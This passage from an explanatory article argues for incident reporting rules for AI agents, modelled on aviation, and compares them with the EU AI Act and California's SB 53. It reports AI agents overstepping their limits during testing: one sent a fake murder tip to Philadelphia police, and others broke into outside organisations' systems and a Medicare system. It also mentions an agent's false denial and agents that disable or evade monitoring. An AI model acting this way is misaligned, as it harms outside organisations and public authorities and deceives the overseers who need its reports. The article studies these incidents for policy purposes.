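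The second incident took place on 18 July, when Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form there as though it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police in the second week of October, Fortune reports, and they then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. A spam filter had prevented the harm, but the police criticised Anthropic for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

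The summer's break-ins followed the same pattern. Two of the organisations hadn't detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found them by searching old records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

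### Would aviation's reporting rules work for agents?

American aviation rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, immediately after an accident. The same duty applies to listed serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody was hurt. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB then investigates the cause, and American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. NASA runs a separate confidential system for pilots to report their own mistakes. The FAA generally won't fine a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days.

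The list of reportable events would transfer well. A regulator could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, disables its monitoring or sends false information to a public authority, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases would both qualify. Minor failures are probably too numerous to report one by one, so companies could report only the listed events individually and give totals for the rest.

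The deadline is less straightforward. Aviation can require immediate reports because operators normally know about an accident at once. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. If the deadline had run from that date, even an immediate report would have reached Australia nearly eight weeks after the breach. Rules for agents therefore need to require operators to look for incidents as well as report them, for example by regularly searching the agents' records. Operators also need somewhere to send the report. Airlines know whom to call, whereas OpenAI used a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day.

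Investigators may learn more from an agent's transcript than from a flight recorder, because the transcript can record every command and result. But the transcript is on the company's servers, and outsiders currently depend on the company's willingness to share it. Anthropic has cooperated with METR, and it published its October assessment alongside a report from AISI, which is independent of Anthropic but had run the tests in question and connected them to the internet. Aviation tries to avoid having investigators examine their own work by giving the inquiry to a body that neither built nor operated the aircraft.

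Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that AI governance can learn from existing systems such as aviation safety reporting and the monitoring of medicines and financial transactions. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems while they are in use, and found that 15 already had commercial technology behind them. However, they are ready to use only if the company running the AI system cooperates. Companies do not always cooperate. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could punish the omission because Cruise had a legal duty to report.

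### What AI law requires now

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the law on fundamental rights. The provider must first establish a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also investigate, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that no specific rule requires it to report what the investigation found. Other users of a faulty agent might therefore never learn why it failed, whereas airlines can read about another airline's crash and check their own aircraft.

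The makers of the most powerful models must separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The code of practice that most of the large companies have signed sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which could cover an agent's attack on an outside organisation. A false murder tip that ends up in a spam folder would probably not have to be reported under either set of rules.

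California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets a similar 15-day deadline for the largest developers to report incidents. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's false denial might not meet the condition about risk. A near miss in aviation can be reportable because it might have ended badly, but these laws exclude many of the agent failures that companies could learn from with the least harm.

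Much of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. In September OpenAI published six reports of concerning behaviour and promised to track such behaviour more closely, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). These reports are valuable, but the company decides which cases to include and when to publish them.

An official investigator would need people who can work out why an agent failed, and Europe is short of them. Gardhouse and colleagues put the AI Office's staff at 125 in late 2025, including lawyers and economists. Base salaries for its senior technical posts run from $52,000 to $109,000, while METR offers research engineers $200,000 to $340,000. Reconstructing an incident may also require running the same model again under the same conditions, and the Act doesn't explain how the AI Office would get the computing power for that.
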